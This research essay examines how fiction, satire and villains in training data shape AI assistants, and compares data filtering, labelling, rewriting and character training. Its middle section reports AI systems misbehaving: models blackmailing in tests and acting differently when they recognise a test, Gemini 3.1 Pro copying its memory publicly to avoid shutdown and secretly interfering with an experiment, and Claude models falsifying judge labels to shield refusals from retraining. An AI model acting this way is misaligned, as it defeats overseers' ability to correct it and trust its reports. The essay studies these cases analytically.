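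Several readers defended Anthropic in the comments on his post. One argued that he had confused the cause of the blackmail with the best way to stop it. Advice could be the better remedy even if fiction was the cause, and the success of the stories at least shows that expectations from pretraining still affect a model after later training. The reader conceded that the research does not specifically show that stories about misaligned AIs were responsible, and thought the contrived scenario and the model's readiness to play a role had probably mattered a good deal too. This seems about right, since the research makes science fiction a plausible cause but gives little reason to blame it over other fiction.

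Lermen also worries about who gets the blame. If people believe that writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous, novelists and critics of AI companies may feel pressure to keep quiet. He argues that a company that trains a model on *Terminator* and gets a killer robot is responsible for the result, since the writers had no idea anyone would use their stories this way. He weakly favours leaving stories about psychotic AIs out of pretraining, but not essays that explain why an AI might seek power. He thinks a very capable AI would work out the advantages of power for itself, so removing the stories would not make it safe.

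Finn (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*. He compares training models on current data to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and hardly any good ones, and he welcomes Anthropic's stories as an improvement in the model's "imagination diet". However, children also hear many stories about wolves and witches, and most children seem to understand whose side the story is on.

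### What later models do

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence of good character in Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained that model and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released models, on close imitations of the test. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the model's behaviour on a wider set of such scenarios as almost perfect, with a few edge cases, but Anthropic did not publish the full results. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its answers to show what it would do in a real situation.

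Sonnet 4.5 also recognised the test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for reading some of a model's internal activity as words. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, before it had written anything, these words included "fake" and "fictional". The model never blackmailed the executive in ordinary runs, but it did in about 7 percent of runs when the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with recognising a test.

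This result fits poorly with Anthropic's diagnosis. If a model blackmails people because it thinks it is in a story, making it less aware of the fiction should reduce blackmail, but here blackmail increased. The most likely explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 took the scenario for a test, not a story, and had learned to behave well in tests. CivAI's *Situational awareness can look a lot like alignment* reports similar evidence from a small informal trial, in which a line telling Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to consider that they might be in an evaluation prevented blackmail in all of about 15 attempts. Recognising that a scenario is invented may therefore increase or reduce blackmail, depending on whether the model takes it for a story or a test.

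Newer models still misbehave in other situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six companies in simulated jobs. In one job, the model objected to an experiment that would remove another AI's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13, but told the team each time.

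Claude models did worse as judges of other AIs. They read transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and had to label whether the AI had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time when the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 3 percent of the time when the prompt reversed the consequences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong 11 percent of the time under the first prompt, though the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend. They were also looking for failures throughout the study, and they warn against using their figures to rank companies.

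Few of these failures look as if they came from films about evil machines. A judge that falsifies a label to protect a principle more closely resembles the hero of a story about a decent official in a bad institution. If fiction does shape how assistants behave, admirable characters who break rules for a good cause could also contribute to such failures, although ethical training alone could produce the same behaviour. The failure closest to science fiction came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a scenario where its operator told it to shut down. To avoid deletion, it copied its memory files to a public site, with a request that readers make copies of their own.

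## What follows for choosing data and for character training

Anthropic responded to Claude's blackmail mainly by adding training text: stories about good AIs, documents about its principles and examples of careful advice. A developer worried about satire and villains can keep such text as it is, remove it, label or rewrite it, or outweigh it with other text. Researchers have tried all of these options on abusive or dangerous writing but not on satire, so their results apply to Swift only indirectly.

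### Keeping it

The main argument for keeping bad text is that a model with more examples of something can represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on cleaned web pages mixed with 0 to 25 percent posts from the abusive forum 4chan.

A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap *entanglement* and define it for a concept *i* as

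*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

where *v*ᵢ is the concept's direction, with length 1, and the maximum is over all the other concepts *j*. At 0 the concept has a direction to itself, and at 1 it shares one with another concept. If toxicity shares much of its direction with slang, for example, suppressing one also damages the other. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as the researchers added data that contained it.

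They then steered the larger models away from toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the table, a lower toxicity score is better, and a lower loss means the model still predicts ordinary text well.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
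| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on them was less toxic than the clean one and predicted ordinary text about as well. Strong steering brought toxicity close to zero on one test but made the model considerably worse at predicting text. The benefit was greatest with about 10 percent 4chan data and shrank above that. Training the models to prefer better answers also left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one (27.5 on the ToxiGen prompts, compared with 38.9), while ordinary fine-tuning made little difference.

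All of this depends on the later step, since a developer who kept the posts without it would have a more abusive model. The result may also not carry over to satire, because these tests score the wording of an answer. Swift's planner is courteous, and a model that had learned to put a price on the poor as politely as he does would probably pass them. Still, if the principle is general, a corpus with plenty of satire might give a model a more distinct representation of irony, which would help anyone trying to suppress the sarcastic advice that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

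### Removing it

Removal is the simplest treatment, since a model can't pick up the planner's outlook from a pamphlet that isn't in its training data. The evidence for it is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that a model gave fewer misaligned answers when writing about AI was filtered out of its training data, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that removing harmful text made a model easier to misuse.

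Maini and colleagues scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
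|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Also moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |
| Also tags on unsafe text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues think that the model trained only on the safest documents hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because its training data contained none. This is plausible and need not conflict with the result for writing about AI. Tice and colleagues tested how a model predicts an AI will behave, and removing stories about bad AIs should make it less likely to predict bad behavior. Refusing a harmful request is a different task, which may require some exposure to harmful text.

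A model presumably needs to have seen some satire to recognise it, and a developer who removed satire from the training data might not notice the loss. Models trained on the raw data and on the safest documents had almost the same average scores on nine general tests (42.8 and 42.7 percent, respectively), but none of those tests measures understanding of irony.

### How filters remove a critique with its target

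Philosophers distinguish between using a phrase, as in asserting that vaccines alter DNA, and mentioning it, as in writing that "vaccines alter DNA" is a myth. A filter triggered by the phrase will remove both the false claim and its correction from the corpus.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often this happens with replies that challenge hateful or false posts. GPT-4, then one of the best models, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. When the researchers asked it only to find hateful or false posts, it wrongly flagged 9 percent and 10 percent of these replies, respectively. An older program for detecting fake news flagged 98 percent. GPT-4 flagged about 16 percent of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with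 5 percent of those it had classified correctly.

These errors suggest that models may struggle with satire. The models did better when a reply disagreed strongly, using words such as "fake" or "lying". They made more mistakes when a reply contained quotation marks, even though these should help. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of those with quotation marks and 10 percent of those without, though few replies contained any. A satirist usually gives neither signal. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that an ironic speaker in effect mentions a view to mock it. If so, satire mentions views without putting them in quotation marks.

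These models are now old, and even GPT-4 improved a great deal when the prompt explained the distinction, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its false alarms fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation, while it missed only slightly more of the genuine cases. GPT-5.6 would presumably do better still, since it scored almost perfectly at explaining satirical news.

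But a developer has to filter trillions of words, which favours crude rules and models that are cheap to run. Maini and colleagues scored texts with a seven-billion-parameter model and a smaller classifier, and used the higher score to miss as little harm as possible. They instructed the model to consider context and tone, but their criteria list sarcastic remarks as a sign of a slightly unsafe text. They did not instruct it to consider whether the author endorses what a speaker says.

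One model tried for this job, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a score of 4 to an article about home-made robotic sunglasses. The article opens with a joke describing the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at anyone who goes outside. The explanation the model generated cited a suggestion of self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. Tice and colleagues' blocklist matched only words, so it would remove a review that condemns HAL 9000 as well as the film's script.

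### Labelling and rewriting it

Labeling a text keeps it in the corpus but lets the model distinguish it from the rest. Li and colleagues compared their approach with two older labeling methods. One adds a toxicity score after each sentence, and the other starts each post with a statement that it is or isn't toxic. The developer then prompts the finished model with the label for harmless text. The statement reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on the ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on the other set of prompts.

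Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe documents, making up 5 percent of their length, and never in safe ones. When the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Harmful requests then succeeded about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent when the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning. The model therefore seems to need the marker when it first learns about the text.

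Labels depend on an accurate filter. A filter that mistakes mentioning a bigoted view for endorsing it will mark a satirist's article as dangerous, and the model will learn to avoid satire as well as bigotry. The moral reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted are more informative because they explain what is wrong with a text, but they helped only when later training used the same speaker. Research on inoculation prompting also suggests that a label can confine bad behaviour to a context without removing it.

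Rewriting goes further and replaces the text. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B turn moderately unsafe documents into podcasts, textbook chapters, school lessons and conversations, mostly for children of about twelve. In one example, the original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version begins with a child asking about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explaining that racism made some people do very hurtful things. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs, which is the detail in the original that reveals the most about the people who bought them.

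The rewriting instructions require every sentence to be safe even out of context. This rules out irony, because a reader should reject an ironic sentence if it stands alone. A rewritten *Modest Proposal* could explain that Swift was angry about poverty in Ireland, but it could not present the plan in the narrator's own voice.

Rewriting seems to make models safer. In Maini and colleagues' figures, the rewritten documents lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 5.1 for the moral lessons, although the researchers describe the lessons as the largest gain. The order in which they added the data may have affected these numbers, and training on refusals is direct practice for the test.

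### Outweighing it

Developers can also keep the bad text and add enough good text to change what the model predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining* this worked much better than filtering, and Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail in a similar way. This approach is useful for satire because developers don't have to identify it first. They can add text that treats the poor as people without having to determine whether Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is sincere.

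This approach requires producing new documents, and it slightly reduced the general ability of Tice and colleagues' models. The added text also has to address the specific habit it is meant to counter. Thousands of stories in which an AI accepts being shut down would probably do little to counter a habit of treating people as expenses.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which describes an attempt to reproduce model spec midtraining on six models, gives another reason for caution. The method trains a model on documents that explain its intended values before fine-tuning it on examples of those values. Here, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese to a broader value, either affordability or support for America, and some of the models were then trained on examples of liking cream cheese.

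The documents often shifted the broader value by themselves. There was only weak evidence that they changed what the models learned from the later examples, and the results varied a lot between models. If the same is true of fiction, essays explaining what satirists believe might improve a model's attitudes without changing what it learns from later satire in its training data.

### One article under each treatment

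Suppose a small satirical site publishes an article titled "Council Praised for Renting Benches to the Homeless by the Hour". In it, a spokesman explains that rough sleepers had been enjoying premium outdoor furniture at no cost, and adds that the first ten minutes will stay free for anyone in work. The writer is mocking a council that has removed its benches. The treatments would affect this article in fairly predictable ways.

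If the developer keeps the satirical page, the program that collects it will probably drop the site's masthead. The text will still include the spokesman's reasoning and the absurd details that expose it, but the model will have to infer the irony from the text alone. It may learn more about how spokesmen justify such things than about why the writer is angry.

A filter like Maini and colleagues' would give the article at least a 2 for its sarcasm, and perhaps a 3 for its remarks about the homeless, so a corpus limited to documents scored 0 would exclude it. The filter might also remove a newspaper column that quotes the spokesman to attack him. But it could well keep a real council's press release about making street furniture pay for itself, because the release is polite and contains no jokes. The model would then be trained on the reasoning without the mockery, which is the opposite of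 what the developer wanted.

Rewriting would turn the article into something like a lesson about kindness to homeless people. The lesson would state the writer's disapproval openly, but lose the joke and the practice in working out what the writer meant. It might also introduce a falsehood. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B, which Maini and colleagues used for rewriting, was much better at explaining what a satirist believed than at identifying the real target. The model could easily write a lesson that condemns the charge for benches but teaches children that a council really introduced one.

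Maini and colleagues' marker would keep every word of the article but flag it in the same way as a sincere attack on the homeless. A short note at the top, explaining that the article is satire and that its writer objects to removing benches, would preserve much more of the meaning. The note would also come before the spokesman's words, and the experiments on inoculation prompting suggest that an explanation helps most there. A developer could automatically add at least the statement that the article is satire to every page from a known satirical site, though not to copies elsewhere.

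To outweigh the article, the developer would leave it unchanged and add other texts, such as accounts of officials who ask what homeless people need before buying the benches. This keeps both the joke and the critique, and it doesn't matter whether anyone noticed the irony. But the developer would need many such accounts, and nobody knows how many.

Removing satire looks like the worst of these choices, since it can take out the critique and leave sincere statements of the views it criticizes in the data. Adding a note is probably best when the developer knows that a text is satirical.

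### Training a character

Whatever characters the corpus contains, post-training strongly influences which of them the assistant resembles. AI companies use *character training* to give an assistant stable traits and values, but they had published few details of their methods before *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released the first open version, which has three stages.

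The developer first writes a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a loving assistant, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) likewise recommends describing who the model is. Under the persona selection model, "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a character, while a rule about what to do in a particular situation is tied to that situation.

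In the second stage, *distillation*, a larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The smaller model that the developer is training answers the same prompts without the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation then teaches the smaller model to favour the answers in character. For each prompt, it reduces the loss

−ln σ(β [ln(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*₀(*y*⁻))])

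where *y*⁺ is the answer in character and *y*⁻ the ordinary one, *p* is the probability that the model now gives an answer and *p*₀ the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from its old kind of answer to the new kind.

In the last stage, *introspection*, the model generates more training data about its own character. It writes 10,000 answers to ten prompts, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and has 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on this material adds details that the constitution left out.

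Maiya and colleagues compare a deep character to an actor's behaviour offstage, and a shallow one to a performance. To tell them apart, they instructed the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then had a classifier guess the character from the answer. Prompted characters often gave way to the usual helpful assistant, while trained ones mostly persisted. In another test, the original Llama model gave the first answer in its ordinary voice and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the character after all three stages, and 0.79 without introspection.

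The sarcastic character is the most relevant to irony. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the sarcastic Llama congratulated the user on another brilliant observation from the internet, then pointed out that doctors generally get paid either way. When a user asked where to buy steroids, it joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and mentioned legal supplements. Here the assistant mocks a bad idea while its own stance is sound, unlike the misaligned models in which Wang and colleagues found sarcasm in the form of harmful advice. Two examples don't show that the character is safe, but they suggest that an assistant can learn an ironic manner without the surface values that often come with it.

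Open Character Training can instill a bad character as firmly as a good one. Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 67 to 54 percent after it was trained as the saboteur, apparently because its constitution called for subtly misleading answers. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Open Character Training made Llama defend Darwin's outdated beliefs far more often than ordinary role-play training did. The method therefore seems well suited to shaping the assistant's own character but badly suited to teaching it to play Iago. Maiya and colleagues tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters and relied on other models to judge the results.

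### Reasons as well as rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is much longer than Maiya and colleagues' lists. Nolan (2026) describes it as a move from a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to teaching the model why it should act in certain ways.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be very damaging, because rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to argue a model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, so Askell and colleagues prefer judgement elsewhere, and they try to give reasons even for the rules they keep.

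They also worry about what a model infers about itself from a rule. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and that could affect its behaviour elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a rule against ever writing a cruel character might teach a model to care about looking blameless rather than about cruelty itself.

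A rule about words would also make the same mistake as a filter that confuses use with mention. It would treat Swift's sentences about selling children as if he meant them. A model that had learned why it is wrong to demean the poor could in principle recognize that Swift objects to it for the same reason. No one has tested whether training on reasons improves a model's handling of irony.

The evidence on whether giving reasons helps is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that refusals with ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour far more than plain refusals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) also cites earlier research on model spec midtraining, in which explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

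In Khursheed and colleagues' own experiment, however, the reasons a constitution gave for its rules made little difference to how readily models learned to break them, or to the models' scores for honesty and misalignment. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm. One gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a rule about supporting America. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking some of the rules.

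However, the reasons in this experiment were rather poor. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A model could act consistently with that reason and still help with something harmful that nobody would trace to an American company. The experiment shows that adding just any reason isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about reasons that explain why causing harm is wrong.

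### Voicing a villain as an author does

Shakespeare wrote Iago's speeches without wanting to ruin anyone. Many developers would like an assistant that can likewise write convincing lines for a manipulative character when a novelist asks, then return to its own values for the next question. A model can fail by taking on the villain's values, as some of the models fine-tuned on villains seemed to do, or by writing unconvincing villains.

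Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured how convincing the villains are. Their Moral RolePlay benchmark has 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* is an example of a moral paragon, and the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon is an example of a villain. The prompt describes the character and the scene and tells the model that it is an expert actor. A second model then lists the places where the performance doesn't fit the character and rates each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

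*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of these ratings, *D*ₘ the highest of them and *T* the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 1, would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

The tested models averaged 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop is between good people with flaws and egoists, so the models seem to have trouble with selfishness as well as evil. Reasoning before answering did not help. Among villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lowered scores the most.

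GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on, both wrote a scene in which two scheming rulers from a fantasy series meet. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude had the rulers shout insults until one threatened to send the other back "in pieces". Yi and colleagues think safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression, so the model writes anger in place of scheming.

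Yi and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned models have the most trouble playing villains, noting that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top for general conversation but 16th of 18 for villains. Their figures support this less well than they suggest. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 between paragons and villains, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by only 0.64, less than the 0.72 for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.81, but Opus 4.1's fell by 0.67, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models ranked below Claude Opus 4.1 for villains came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Yi and colleagues do not single out either for strong alignment.

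The models also had trouble with some virtues, losing more marks on loyal paragons (3.43) than on cruel villains (3.33). Scheming characters may simply be hard to write, because the model has to keep track of what each one knows and hides. To show that safety training is responsible, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training.

If safety training is to blame, weak villains may be an acceptable loss. Far more people ask a chatbot for advice than for a convincing villain, and Yi and colleagues accept that alignment prevents real harm. A model that writes poor manipulation in fiction also gives less help to someone who wants to copy the technique. But the benchmark measures only how well a performance fits the character, so it doesn't show that weaker villains made anyone safer. Claude's version of the scene was less cunning than GLM-4.6's, but more violent.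 The loss also matters in practice, since someone teaching pensioners to recognise fraud needs a plausible fraudster.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. Zhao and colleagues' penalty made their role-playing models much safer and only slightly worse at their roles. Developers could also make the author's position explicit in the training examples by having the user ask for a villain's speech as part of a story. The request then explains the cruelty, much as a request for teaching material explained the insecure code, so the model is less likely to learn it as a trait of the assistant. Later experiments on such framing show that the model might still answer somewhat like the villain when a serious question resembles the story, so developers would need to check the assistant's advice on the same subjects as well as its fiction.
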